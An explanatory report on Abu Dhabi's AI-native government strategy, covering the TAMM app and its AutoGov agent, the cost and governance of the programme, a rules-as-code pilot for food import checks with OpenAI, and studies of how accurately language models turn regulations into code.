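# Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion plan for an AI-native government

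## What Abu Dhabi is paying for

The government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is spending 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) between 2025 and 2027 to become what it calls the world's first "AI-native" government, or roughly, one that designs its work around artificial intelligence from the start. Residents use the programme mainly through TAMM (Arabic for "consider it done"), an app and website that brings together public services and some private ones.

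The business magazine Fortune covered the plan on 14 October 2026 in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026). The article drew on remarks that Ruba Al Hassan had made the week before at Ai Everything, a conference in Abu Dhabi. Al Hassan directs strategic affairs and future foresight at the Department of Government Enablement (DGE), which runs both the digital strategy and TAMM. She gave the example of car registration, which a resident can authorise the app to renew through AutoGov, a TAMM feature that handles recurring tasks. "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it," she said.

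All this depends on people being comfortable with a government that acts for them. Asked about that, Al Hassan pointed to the government's record of finishing projects and its handling of the pandemic. Rashid cited the 2026 Trust Barometer, a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which 86% of respondents in the UAE said they trust their government to "do the right thing", compared with 53% across 28 other countries. The survey measures general trust across the whole federation, so it is weak evidence of whether people in Abu Dhabi want software to renew their licences.

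### The strategy behind the figure

The $3.5 billion was not new money in October 2026. Sharma (2025), in *Abu Dhabi aims to become world's first fully AI-native government*, had reported the same sum 21 months earlier, when the emirate launched its Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027. The law firm Akin, in *Abu Dhabi Aims to be World's First Fully AI-Native Government* (2025), dates the announcement to 21 January 2025. DGE set out the targets in its own release, *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*:

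- **Processes.** The government is to digitise and automate 100% of them.
- **Computing.** All government operations are to run on a sovereign cloud. Cloud computing means renting processing and storage in someone's data centre instead of owning the machines. A cloud is "sovereign" when the computing stays inside the country and under its legal control, even if a foreign company supplies the technology.
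- **Back office.** Every entity is to share one enterprise resource planning system, the software in which a large organisation keeps its accounts, purchasing and staff records. DGE already runs a shared platform of this sort, called ADERP.
- **AI.** Government services are to include more than 200 "AI solutions".
- **Training.** A programme called AI for All teaches citizens to use AI, and civil servants get training of their own.

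The release also includes a promise of common rules for cybersecurity. Training has continued to grow since then. At the conference where Al Hassan spoke, officials announced another scheme, AiNative, for citizens, residents and government employees, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches major training programme to teach AI skills* (2026).

Much of this list is ordinary IT work rather than AI. Any large government might move to a cloud and merge its accounting systems, and many have tried to do so without using language models. This work is arguably a precondition for the AI, since software cannot check an application against records spread across many incompatible databases. But readers who take the headline to mean that Abu Dhabi is spending $3.5 billion on AI have probably been misled. When the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) reported the strategy's approval, it called the 13 billion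 dirhams an "investment in digital infrastructure", which fits the targets better.

DGE expects the strategy to contribute more than 24 billion dirhams to the emirate's GDP by 2027 and to create more than 5,000 jobs in support of Emiratisation, the policy of bringing more UAE citizens into employment. It announced the GDP figure without giving a method or saying whether it is a yearly amount or a total for the period. Government spending on local goods and services is itself part of GDP, so some of the 24 billion could be the plan's own 13 billion dirhams of spending. A contribution to GDP is also not a saving to the treasury, so the forecast cannot show that the programme pays for itself.

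### How much, and how much of it is new

The Abu Dhabi government does not appear to have published a breakdown of the budget. The Department of Government Enablement (DGE, 2025) repeated the total on 30 September 2025 in an update on AI across the administration, and again in its January 2026 review of the year (DGE, 2026). In August 2026 DGE gave the same figure of 13 billion dirhams to the Arabic-language newspaper *Emarat Al Youm*, where Bayoumi (2026) reported it alongside the same forecasts for GDP and jobs. DGE did not divide the sum between cloud, software, AI and training, or by year, on any of these occasions.

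A few of the purchases are public. According to the UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP*, Abu Dhabi has an agreement for a sovereign cloud with Microsoft and Core42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. The cloud is meant to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day between government entities, citizens, residents and businesses. The telecoms company e& is providing a data centre for all of the emirate's 40-plus government entities. The Department of Government Enablement calls the data centre a milestone "in line with" the 13-billion-dirham strategy, but that wording doesn't make clear whether the strategy's budget pays for it or e& bears some of the cost.

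The share of the 13 billion that is new spending is just as unclear. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi to invest in $3.54 billion government digital strategy* (2025) noted that the emirate had already invested heavily in digitisation for seven or eight years. A government of this size would have paid for servers, software licences and technical staff in 2025 even without the strategy. The 13 billion could be on top of those costs, or it could be largely the old computing budget under a new name. The answer is presumably somewhere in between, but the published figures do not show where, and this matters when weighing the benefits against the cost.

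Thirteen billion dirhams is $3.54 billion at the rate used in Economy Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Government to invest $3.54 billion under new Digital Strategy 2025-2027*. DGE puts the emirate's population above 4.1 million, so the strategy costs roughly $860 per resident over three years, or a little under $290 a year. Most governments would consider that a very large amount to spend on information technology reform, but it is modest for Abu Dhabi. The rating agency S&P puts the emirate's spending at about 300 billion dirhams a year, Aletihad (2026) reported. The strategy averages 4.3 billion dirhams a year, or 1.4% of that.

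### Who decides

Each of the UAE's seven emirates has its own ruler and government, alongside a federal government with separate ministries and a separate budget. The UAE Ministry of Finance's *UAE Federal Budget 2025* sets the federal budget at 71.5 billion dirhams, less than a quarter of what Abu Dhabi spends. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan leads both governments, as Ruler of Abu Dhabi and President of the UAE, and residents can use TAMM to renew passports and Emirates ID cards, which are federal documents. But the 13 billion dirhams belong to the emirate alone and are separate from the federal government's own plan for AI agents. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) covered the expansion of that federal plan in November.

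The emirate's main decisions go through the Executive Council, which is in effect its cabinet. The council's chairman, Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, approved the digital strategy at its first meeting of 2025. The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council also reviews the strategy. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Deputy Ruler, chaired its review meeting in October 2025, which the Crown Prince attended, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025).

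DGE carries out the strategy. The Ruler created it in September 2023 by Law No. 14 (Abu Dhabi Government, *The Official Gazette*, 2023). The law merged the Department of Government Support, the Human Resources Authority, the Abu Dhabi School of Government and the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority into DGE. The Statistics Centre became an affiliate. One department therefore sets the rules for public-sector hiring, procurement, training and computing, which most countries divide among several ministries.

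DGE's powers under the law explain much of how the programme moves forward. DGE proposes policy in its field, and the Executive Council approves it. DGE manages data sharing between government entities and approves any request to connect one entity's systems to another's. It also develops and runs TAMM, the unified services platform. All entities, as well as public and private companies, must give DGE the documents and information it needs for its work. The maximum fine for violating the law is 10 million dirhams, and DGE can also place an entity under financial, administrative and technical supervision. The main way to avoid the rules is an exemption from the Executive Council, which can release any government entity from all or some of them.

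More than 40 entities, including the departments of health, education and economic development, still provide the services themselves. Each now has a senior officer responsible for data and AI. Al Hassan told Rashid that delegations from Europe and South Asia often ask how Abu Dhabi got its departments to cooperate. She described meetings of eight government groups that agree on the shared goal before the talks start: "There is no more fighting. There is a discussion." Good habits may explain some of this cooperation, but the law's fines and the Crown Prince's prior approval of the plan must also contribute.

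### From separate portals to TAMM 4.0

Before TAMM, a resident had to know which agency did what. Wesam Lootah, DGE's director general for digital government, recalled "80 different websites and apps" in an interview for Yovchev's *TAMM & AI in Government* (2026). According to a case study by Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, someone with a newborn to register, a fine to pay and a document about to expire might have had to go to a different agency for each.

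The first version dates from February 2018. TahawulTech reported that Sheikh Hazza bin Zayed, then deputy chairman of the Executive Council, inaugurated the "Tam" system (its spelling) around the same time as the government set up a new authority for smart services. The authority soon published a roadmap, carried by Zawya, for putting 1,600 government services on a single platform. The work was part of Ghadan 21, then the emirate's accelerator programme.

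Progress was steady but not especially fast. By October 2022 the app offered more than 700 services from over 30 entities, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2022). Four years later Lootah put the number at more than 1,170. These counts are not directly comparable with the 1,600 services in the original roadmap, because agencies can merge or split services and TAMM now lists private ones as well.

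Up to this point TAMM was a well-organised website with an app, like those several other governments have built. TAMM 3.0, which DGE launched in October 2024 at GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, added an AI assistant. The Department of Government Enablement (2024) described an assistant that users could speak to in Arabic or English, on a platform of more than 800 services. The Abu Dhabi Media Office (2024) listed a chat function and AI-enabled bill payment among the upgrades. Assistants like this generally use a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can read, write and answer questions in ordinary language. TAMM 3.0 came out three months before the government announced the 13 billion dirhams, so the project was already well under way when it became part of the strategy.

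TAMM 4.0 followed in October 2025 and introduced AutoGov, which the Department of Government Enablement (2025) called the world's first "transactional AI public servant". The release also included a translator and a guide that scans documents and talks users through a form. The previous version answered questions, but AutoGov is an AI agent, which means it can also take actions such as filing a form or making a payment. A user may catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already made a payment by the time the user notices a mistake.

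The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) also uses the phrase "proactive service", which means a public service that the government starts without waiting for an application. In its September 2025 update, DGE described AI that monitors "life events" and triggers the relevant services without forms. A proactive service doesn't need AI, since a database could send a renewal notice thirty days before a licence expires. Many AI agents act only when asked, but Abu Dhabi is trying to build software that both notices a need and deals with it.

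Rasheed (2026), in *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026*, reported that the government would present the latest version of TAMM and an AI platform for government procurement at the fair, which opens on 7 December 2026. The 2027 goal had not changed.

### What "AI-native" specifies

The Department of Government Enablement's *About DGE* page defines AI-native government as "embedding intelligence, automation, and data-driven decision-making across the entire public sector", and also describes reimagining how government anticipates needs and removes friction. The general direction is clear enough, but the definition includes no test that an outsider could use at the end of 2027 to decide whether Abu Dhabi had achieved this.

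Officials have also described the scope of the ambition differently. In January 2025 the Media Office wrote of integrating AI fully into the government's *digital services*. By August 2026 DGE's chairman, Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, was describing to Bayoumi a government with AI at the core of every decision it takes and every service it offers. The earlier description could fit a very good app, while the later one covers planning, budgets, inspections and permits, and would raise much harder questions about who is responsible for a decision.

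The numerical targets are firmer, but they measure something else. A process can be fully digitised and automated without any AI, as a bank's standing orders are, so the government could reach 100% with ordinary software. The target of 200 AI solutions counts tools that vary enormously in size. Lootah told Yovchev that more than 100 AI uses were live by October 2026. One monitors more than 625 road cameras for hazards, and another shows patient information to more than 10,000 physicians. Each presumably counts as one solution, as would a tool that sorts one office's email.

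None of the strategy's published targets sets an accuracy rate for the AI or specifies which decisions must stay with a human official. DGE does write of "preserving human oversight and accountability", and Lootah spoke of choosing explicitly, for each system, where the human keeps full authority. Those choices will matter more to a resident whose application fails than the number of systems in use will.

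## How the app acts for residents

AutoGov relies on older parts of TAMM that have little to do with AI. To renew someone's car registration, software has to identify the person, read several agencies' records, and take a payment. Abu Dhabi could do all of this by 2023, a year before it launched the current AI assistant.

### Identity, records and payments

Residents log in with UAE Pass, the national digital identity, which they set up using their Emirates ID card. TAMM uses the login to identify whose records to fetch. Gulf News reported that the home page shows users their outstanding fines and bills, and that the app also contains their Emirates ID and driving licence.

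The records sit in many separate databases. GovStack's *Digital Leaders Spotlight*, a profile of TAMM as a finalist for a digital government prize in 2023, describes AD Connect, a data exchange that links the databases of local and federal bodies. AD Connect had more than 900 APIs, by TAMM's count. An API is a fixed way for one program to request information or an action from another. For example, a renewal service could check with another agency's system whether a certificate is valid, without anyone uploading a copy. The UAE Government's *Abu Dhabi Digital* describes a "Once only" policy, under which residents submit a document once and AD Connect shares it with government entities and companies from then on.

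Another shared system, AD Pay, collects payments. GovStack's profile also lists a rule engine, software that applies written if-then conditions such as "if a fine is unpaid, stop the renewal". None of these parts needs a language model.

The assistant needs a language model. *Consider it done*, Welsch's article for Microsoft about the previous version of TAMM, lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and JAIS, an Arabic model, among the models available to it. GPT-4 is old by the standards of late 2026, and DGE does not appear to have said which models TAMM 4.0 uses. A language model on its own has no access to a particular resident's fines, so developers usually use the model to work out what the user wants and ordinary software to fetch the records and submit the form. TAMM probably works this way, because according to Microsoft's *From potholes to personalization*, its assistant keeps track of earlier conversations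 and has the status of a user's request, which it could only get from the agencies' records.

### What AutoGov does, step by step

DGE does not appear to have published technical documentation for AutoGov, so outsiders have to rely on launch statements and interviews to understand how it works. Lootah gave Yovchev the clearest outline, saying that AutoGov detects when a licence renewal is approaching, checks eligibility and coordinates the agencies involved. It also pays what the user owes, according to Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI*.

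Users have to set up the app before it can act for them. Lacsina reported in *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025* that they choose preferences and "automation levels" for various recurring services. Shory, which sells car insurance through TAMM, said in an announcement that customers authorise transactions in advance and the app stores their verified data (FF News, *Shory Onboards New Digital Vehicle Insurance Service on TAMM 4.0*).

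| Step | What officials and partners describe | What it would normally take (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user sets preferences and authorises a recurring task | A settings page |
| Deadline | AutoGov detects that a renewal is approaching | A stored expiry date and a daily check |
| Eligibility | AutoGov checks that the user qualifies | Written rules and the agencies' records |
| Coordination | AutoGov deals with each agency involved | Requests through AD Connect |
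| Payment | AutoGov pays what the user owes | A stored card and AD Pay |
| Confirmation | Officials have given little detail | A message and an updated document in the app |

If this is roughly right, AutoGov could renew a licence from start to finish without a language model. A model would help with tasks around the renewal, such as turning "renew everything except my motorbike" into settings or explaining why a renewal had stopped.

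DGE may be doing more than that. Lootah called AutoGov an "agentic AI tool", and the Department of Government Enablement (2025) called it "a self-learning system" in a statement on 15 October 2025, but did not explain what it learns. An AI agent that planned each renewal itself could handle cases that no rule covers. But it would be harder to predict, and there isn't much to gain when the job is nearly the same every time, so a fixed sequence is probably the better engineering choice.

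The public descriptions also differ on when AutoGov acts. According to Shory's announcement, renewals happen on the due date, while Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint Conversations* (2025), a summary of an interview with TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, describes AutoGov renewing documents before they expire. If a payment fails on the last day, the driver could end up with an expired registration, whereas a failure two weeks earlier leaves time to fix it.

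### Renewing a car registration

Al Hassan gives the example of car registration, which takes several steps. According to the UAE Government (2026), an owner must have the car inspected at an authorised centre, insure it, pay all fines, and then apply and pay the registration fee. Cars produced in the last three years don't need the inspection.

Hammad Hanif Pasha, an IT consultant in Abu Dhabi, told Welsch that this used to take three or four days. The timing was hard because the registration had to happen on the day the new insurance began, and an owner who missed that day had to buy a one-day policy to make the dates match. Pasha said that TAMM's chatbot now recommended a type of policy and synchronised it with the registration, and that the only remaining queue was for the inspection. Microsoft, which supplies technology for TAMM, was unlikely to feature an unhappy customer, but matching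 dates is a specific problem that software is well suited to solving.

Pasha was still asking the app to do each of these things. Suppose instead that a resident with a five-year-old car has switched on AutoGov. The car must pass an inspection before its registration can be renewed. TAMM offers inspection appointments, according to dubizzle's *All About TAMM Drive and Transport Service Abu Dhabi*, but someone still has to drive the car there. If it fails, the owner must have it repaired and retested before the renewal can continue.

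The car also needs insurance. According to a guide Shory published in November 2025, customers buying a policy in TAMM confirm the vehicle's details, compare plans from several insurers, choose one and pay by card. Insurance is the one step that involves a real choice, because last year's insurer may no longer be the cheapest, and the owner of an aging car may want to switch from comprehensive insurance to third-party cover, which pays for damage to other people but not to the owner's car. AutoGov could renew the old policy, pick a new one from the user's preferences, or stop and ask. Neither DGE nor Shory appears to have said which it does.

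Unpaid fines, including parking and road-toll penalties, can also hold up the renewal, according to dubizzle's *Guide on Car Registration and Renewal in Abu Dhabi*. Since the UAE Government lets owners pay their fines along with the service fee, AutoGov could in principle pay both at once. But TAMM also lets drivers dispute fines, and a driver who planned to dispute one would not want the app to pay it first. An older guide in The National warned that drivers with pending black points (penalty points for traffic offences) might have to visit the police before renewal.

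If nothing is outstanding, AutoGov pays the fee, which Khaleej Times (2022) put at between 120 and 1,000 dirhams depending on the vehicle, and the owner gets a renewed registration. Much of the checking is older than AutoGov. Abu Dhabi Police's *Abu Dhabi Licensing Department E renewal of Vehicle Licenses* (2021) describes a website where owners picked a car with an expired licence and the system checked for valid insurance, an inspection certificate and unpaid fines. Unlike that website, AutoGov starts the process without the owner and connects it to the insurer and the payment.

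Al Hassan says car registration "just happens". That could be true for a nearly new car whose owner has a working payment card, no fines and no wish to change insurer. For a five-year-old car, AutoGov is closer to a reminder that also does the paperwork, which many owners would still welcome.

Selling the car should end the authorisation. This may soon come up more often, because on 27 November 2026 Abu Dhabi announced a used-car service that draws on government-held vehicle data (Emirates 24|7, *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Marketplace to buy, sell used cars*, 2026). With the sale and the registration in one app, switching off renewals for the previous owner ought to be simple.

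### Coverage, limits and enrolment

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) launched AutoGov on 14 October 2025, giving licence renewals, utility payments and routine healthcare appointments as examples of what the app could manage (DGE, 2025). Al Askar added the national ID card in an interview with Counterpoint Research, and Shory added car insurance in its announcement. DGE does not appear to have published a full list of services AutoGov can handle.

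Some of these tasks require more trust in the app than others. A driver can find out the registration fee in advance, but a utility bill varies, and a leaking pipe could multiply it. Many users would presumably want the app to ask before paying an unusually large bill. To book a health appointment, AutoGov needs to know when the person is free, or at least offer a choice of times. Renewing an ID card may require a new photograph, since in 2024 the Abu Dhabi Media Office listed a real-time photo check among the improvements to Emirates ID renewal. If it does, AutoGov can't finish the renewal in the background.

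Automatic bill payment may also be older than AutoGov. When the Department of Government Enablement launched TAMM 3.0 in 2024, it listed "configuring an automated payment" among the assistant's uses.

In its launch statement for AutoGov, DGE promised that users could set preferences and "customise automation". It did not mention a spending limit, a warning before each payment or a way to cancel. These controls may well exist inside the app. Al Hassan told Rashid that AutoGov is optional, and it would be odd if residents couldn't switch it off. Still, residents should be able to find out which controls exist before signing up, especially since the software will be spending their money.

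TAMM already has a good model for such limits. Users can delegate services to another person and, according to GovStack's profile, specify which services and documents the delegation covers and how long it lasts. An AutoGov authorisation with the same limits, plus a maximum payment, would be much easier to agree to than an open-ended one. It is not clear whether AutoGov works like this.

DGE also does not appear to have published how many people have enrolled in AutoGov, more than a year after the launch. The National (2025) reported in July 2025 that more than 400,000 residents had used TAMM's AI assistant, but that was three months before AutoGov came out. Axios described "near-universal adoption" of TAMM, but that includes people who open the app to pay a parking fine and may never have heard of AutoGov. Without an enrolment figure, it is impossible to tell whether AutoGov has become a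 normal way to deal with the government or a feature that few people have switched on.

### What else the assistant does

Language models do more of the work when residents make requests in their own words. TAMM 4.0 includes Single Prompt, which completes a service from one instruction. Shory's announcement, as carried by FF News, gave the example "renew my Lincoln car insurance with third-party cover". The software has to recognise a request to renew insurance, match "my Lincoln" to a vehicle on the user's record and note the type of cover. Ordinary programs can then do the rest. But the request doesn't specify an insurer or a price, which customers compare for themselves in Shory's longer guide. Single Prompt may therefore save some of its time by skipping that comparison.

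The document guide in TAMM 4.0 uses the phone's camera to check pages in real time. If it detects a blurred page or the wrong certificate, it can prevent a rejection later. No scanner can guarantee the "error-free submissions" that the Department of Government Enablement promised in its AutoGov launch statement.

Snap and Report lets residents report problems in the city with the camera. If a streetlight is broken, Al Askar told Axios, a resident photographs it, AI analyses the image, and TAMM sends the report to the responsible agency. The assistant helps the resident fill in the details and later sends updates on the repair, according to Microsoft. The agency cannot close the request until the resident confirms it.

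An earlier Abu Dhabi government app, CityGuard, already accepted complaints with pictures, video and audio. Image recognition should make it easier to send a report to the right agency, since residents often don't know which one looks after a streetlight. But the rule about closing requests, which doesn't involve AI, is arguably the better idea. It stops agencies from marking their own work as finished, which staff under pressure to clear a backlog might otherwise do too early.

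It does not speed up the repair, though. Al Askar gave no deadline for repairs in the interview and did not explain what happens when a resident never replies or refuses to confirm a repair that the agency considers complete. A city with thousands of reports a month would need a way to handle both cases.

The assistant also has smaller uses, such as giving a photographed meal a letter grade for healthiness. DGE plans to add a digital contact centre to TAMM. Customers will explain what they need in Arabic or English, and the system will direct them to the right agency, as Rasheed reported in November 2026.

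### Help for people who cannot use the app

TAMM also runs staffed service centres. dubizzle's guide lists 16 for driving and vehicle services, including several in remote parts of the emirate such as Liwa and Dalma Island. They open from 8 am to 4 pm Monday to Thursday, close at 1 pm on Friday and are closed at weekends. Anyone with an ordinary office job would have to take time off to visit.

Older residents, disabled people and others who cannot travel to a service centre can call the government contact centre on 800-555 and ask for the TAMM Van to come to them. A larger mobile service centre, with a waiting area, one-to-one help, self-service machines and a drive-through, is intended for remote areas. According to the UAE Government, it starts on Al Hudayriat island, with more places to follow.

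Other help is for people who have a device but get stuck. The Department of Government Enablement added live video and audio support in 2024, and staff can use screen sharing to see where the customer is having trouble. In 2025 it announced hologram pods, mobile booths where a live staff member appears as a hologram to help in Arabic or English. A pod could serve someone without a smartphone, though the hologram probably adds little to an ordinary video screen.

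Regular users of the app sometimes need a person too. Chloe Wilson, who has lived in Abu Dhabi for ten years, told Welsch that an immigration agent had stopped her as she was leaving for Britain because her visa had not fully gone through. She opened TAMM, couldn't find an answer right away, and called the helpline. The person who answered said the record was being updated, and she was able to travel.

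AutoGov seems to be available only through TAMM's digital channels. DGE has not described a way to enrol at a service centre or from the van, although staff there could presumably help a resident set it up. Residents who rely on these routes because they find the app difficult or can't easily leave home may benefit most from not having to renew documents by hand. A relative could help through TAMM's delegation feature, but the delegation covers only the services and period the resident has chosen, so someone has to renew it when it expires.

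## How AI checks applications and helps officials

A resident can submit an application through TAMM in seconds, but an official usually has to check it before anything else happens. On 2 November 2026 the Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, launched a project called Machine-Readable Government to speed up that check. The project turns selected regulations into structured rules. AI compares each application with those rules and links every finding to the clause it is based on. An official then makes the decision.

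### What Machine-Readable Government covers

Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's announcement, describes AI that helps officials with "routine regulatory compliance assessments", including for permits and certificates. So far it covers only food import applications, in a pilot at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority (ADAFSA). The announcement describes the pilot as "already in production", which normally means it handles real cases rather than test data.

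Construction permits, business and freelance licences, procurement, staffing rules and access to government data are to follow, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) reports that only a single pilot exists so far. The CairoScene article also mentions use cases active across 40 government entities, but that number probably refers to the government's AI tools in general, because the Abu Dhabi Media Office gave a similar count for those when it described TAMM 4.0.

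The links to clauses may be the most useful part for applicants. An importer who can see which clause an application failed to meet can fix the problem or argue that the clause does not apply. It is unclear from the announcement whether applicants or only officials will see these links.

CairoScene reported that approvals that used to take days of manual review could take minutes, at any hour. This is a forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with the promise that officials make the final decision. An importer who applies at 2 am might have an AI assessment by 2:05 but would have to wait for an official to come to work and approve the application. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, reported that the partnership with OpenAI began early in 2026, so the pilot went live within a year.

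The government also says the framework is not meant to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas, or in cases that materially affect someone's rights, eligibility or access to essential services, according to CairoScene. AI could presumably still assess these cases as long as an official decided them, but officials are supposed to decide every case anyway. The exclusion would make more sense if DGE, which runs the project, expected software to approve some simple cases by itself later on. It is also hard to tell which cases are excluded. A freelance licence, for example, determines whether someone may legally work for themselves, which looks a lot like eligibility.

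CairoScene reported that once several departments have put their regulations into a common format, officials can look for overlaps and conflicts between them and test a rule change before introducing it. For example, ADAFSA could rerun last year's import applications under a stricter limit and count how many would have failed. Governments often change rules with only a rough idea of who will be affected, so testing changes first might be as valuable as the time saved by faster checks.

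### A food import rule, worked through

ADAFSA's Golden Food Product List, which is meant to get trusted products through the border faster, gives some idea of the requirements there are to convert. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the criteria include five compliant shipments in a row, an approved health certificate from the country of origin, and import requests submitted in advance. Software can easily count the shipments, but checking that each one is compliant is harder because it involves every specification and technical regulation that applies to the product.

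The following rule is invented, as are the shipments, and it is much shorter than a real import regulation.

> Clause 1. The importer must submit the import request at least 24 hours before a shipment of cheese arrives.
>
> Clause 2. The importer must attach a health certificate that the country of origin issued no more than 30 days before arrival.
>
> Clause 3. The cheese must stay at or below 5°C during transport. If it does not, the importer must provide adequate evidence that it is still safe to eat.

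Written as conditions, it might look like this:

- **Clause 1:** If the arrival time minus the request time is at least 24 hours, pass. Otherwise, fail.
- **Clause 2:** If the importer has attached a certificate and it is no more than 30 days old on arrival, pass. Otherwise, fail.
- **Clause 3:** If the highest recorded temperature is 5°C or lower, pass. If it is higher and the importer has attached no evidence, fail. If it is higher and there is evidence, send the case to an official.

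Three shipments then arrive.

| | Shipment A | Shipment B | Shipment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request submitted | 3 days before arrival | 2 days before arrival | 4 days before arrival |
| Age of certificate | 12 days | 41 days | 9 days |
| Highest temperature | 4°C | 4°C | 8°C, for 50 minutes |
| Evidence of safety | Not needed | Not needed | Laboratory test of one pallet out of twelve |
| Clause 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
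| Clause 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Clause 3 | Pass | Pass | Official to judge |
| AI's finding | Meets the rule | Breaks clause 2 | Unresolved under clause 3 |

The first two cases are easy. An official could approve shipment A after a quick look, and shipment B's importer would know to ask for a newer certificate. Shipment C is harder because the decision depends on what counts as "adequate". The laboratory found nothing wrong with the one pallet of cheese it tested, but two experienced inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether one pallet is enough.

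ADAFSA could avoid the problem by defining "adequate" in clause 3, for instance by requiring tests on at least three pallets. Decisions would be faster and more consistent. But whoever wrote that condition would be making policy, and it would reject an importer with good evidence of another kind, such as a sensor inside the cheese showing that it never warmed up. A language model could instead read the laboratory report and produce a plausible assessment of the evidence, but the link to clause 3 would then explain very little, because the actual reasons would come from the model. Sending shipment C to a person is slower but probably right, at least until officials have seen enough of these cases to agree on a standard.

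Even clause 2 requires a choice about which arrival date to use. Suppose a certificate is 28 days old on the day a ship is due, and the ship arrives five days late. If the software uses the actual arrival date, an importer who did everything properly fails the check. A human official might let the shipment through, but the code would not unless someone had planned for late ships.

The conditions also don't cover missing information, which is common. If the temperature record never arrives, the shipment has neither passed nor failed clause 3. Anand, Tan and colleagues (*ARCHER*, 2026) faced a similar problem when they built software to check building designs at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Their checkers can return five results: pass, fail, not applicable, an alert when the design file is incomplete or mislabelled, and a manual check when the case needs a person. A food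 import system would need a similar range of results.

DGE does not appear to have published a technical description of its system, so it is unclear how much of the work the language model does. The model could draft the conditions once, for ordinary software to run, or it could read both the rule and the application each time. The announcement mentions "real-time model computation", which suggests that a model helps process each application, though possibly only by reading dates and temperatures from scanned documents.

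### Rules as code before language models

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, traces the idea of writing law as software to 1986, when researchers put the British Nationality Act into Prolog, a logic programming language. Governments took up the idea much later as "rules as code", which means writing laws or regulations in a form computers can execute, alongside the ordinary text.

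*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates governments' practice of writing law as code to New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales coded its Community Gaming Regulation, and the state's consumer protection agency built a compliance tool that uses the code. France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a language researchers designed for the purpose.

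Catala follows the way lawmakers tend to write, with a general rule first and exceptions afterwards. If two exceptions apply to the same case, the program reports a conflict instead of picking one, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains. Coding a regulation can therefore expose a contradiction that nobody had noticed in the text.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed in its 2020 report *Cracking the Code* that governments produce an official coded version of their rules while drafting them. Companies already turn rules into software, but each uses its own interpretation. Coding a rule during drafting also lets officials change the wording if they discover that a term such as "adequate" has no clear meaning. Abu Dhabi is starting with existing regulations, so its officials would have to amend them or accept any vague wording.

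Given this history, the government's description of the project as a world first depends heavily on the words "AI-native". Language models mainly change the cost of converting regulations into code. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) note in *Law And Order* that Direct File, the US government's tax filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build. If a model can draft the same kind of code in hours, a government can afford to convert many more regulations, provided the drafts are accurate.

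### How accurately models translate regulations

Some early tests of AI-written legal code measured little more than whether the code ran, and code that runs can still apply the wrong rule. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, translated French tax law into the programming language Catala. Its syntax was valid 88.8% of the time, which means only that a computer could read the code. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) also checked what the code contained, using the older GPT-4o to translate 13 US states' data breach laws into Python. Nearly all the code compiled, and for most types of information about the provisions, the model found most of what it should have, with few false entries. Both models are well behind those available now.

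Han and colleagues tested newer models on US tax forms. Each model translated the forms and their instructions into a program, which then had to complete tax returns that accountants had written for a separate benchmark. For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 wrote its program in one pass and got 95% of returns completely right. A single wrong entry makes the whole return wrong, so Claude Opus 5.5 got only 52.5% of returns right even though 89.3% of its entries were correct.

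The researchers then added a repair step. The system ran each program on example returns, found the wrong entries and had the model rewrite the code for them. GPT-6 reached 100%, and Opus 5.5 reached 85%, or 95% when it debugged its whole program in a more conventional way. GPT-6 got only 38% of returns right when it worked them out without writing a program, or 66% with web search. This is a good argument for having a model write rules that ordinary software then runs, instead of asking it to judge every application from scratch.

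Despite the perfect score, mistakes could remain in rules that no test case triggered, because the test returns exercised about 73% of the programs' branches. When Han and colleagues compared 50 of Opus 5.5's entries with a reference program across every possible input, they proved 43 equivalent and found differences in seven. Six were the model's mistakes, and the seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000. Tax forms are also close to a best case, because their instructions already spell out the law step by step for ordinary people.

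Anand and colleagues tested AI on building rules, which are more like the permits that Abu Dhabi wants to cover. They had four models write code to check designs against ten requirements from Singapore's codes of practice, then compared the results with experts' verdicts on 270 parts of building designs. When the models wrote code from the requirement alone, average accuracy was 47%. It rose to 85% when separate AI agents planned, wrote and tested the code against examples that experts had labelled. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 97.6%, while the weakest reached 56%. The researchers scored the best version that each setup produced, which may slightly inflate the results.

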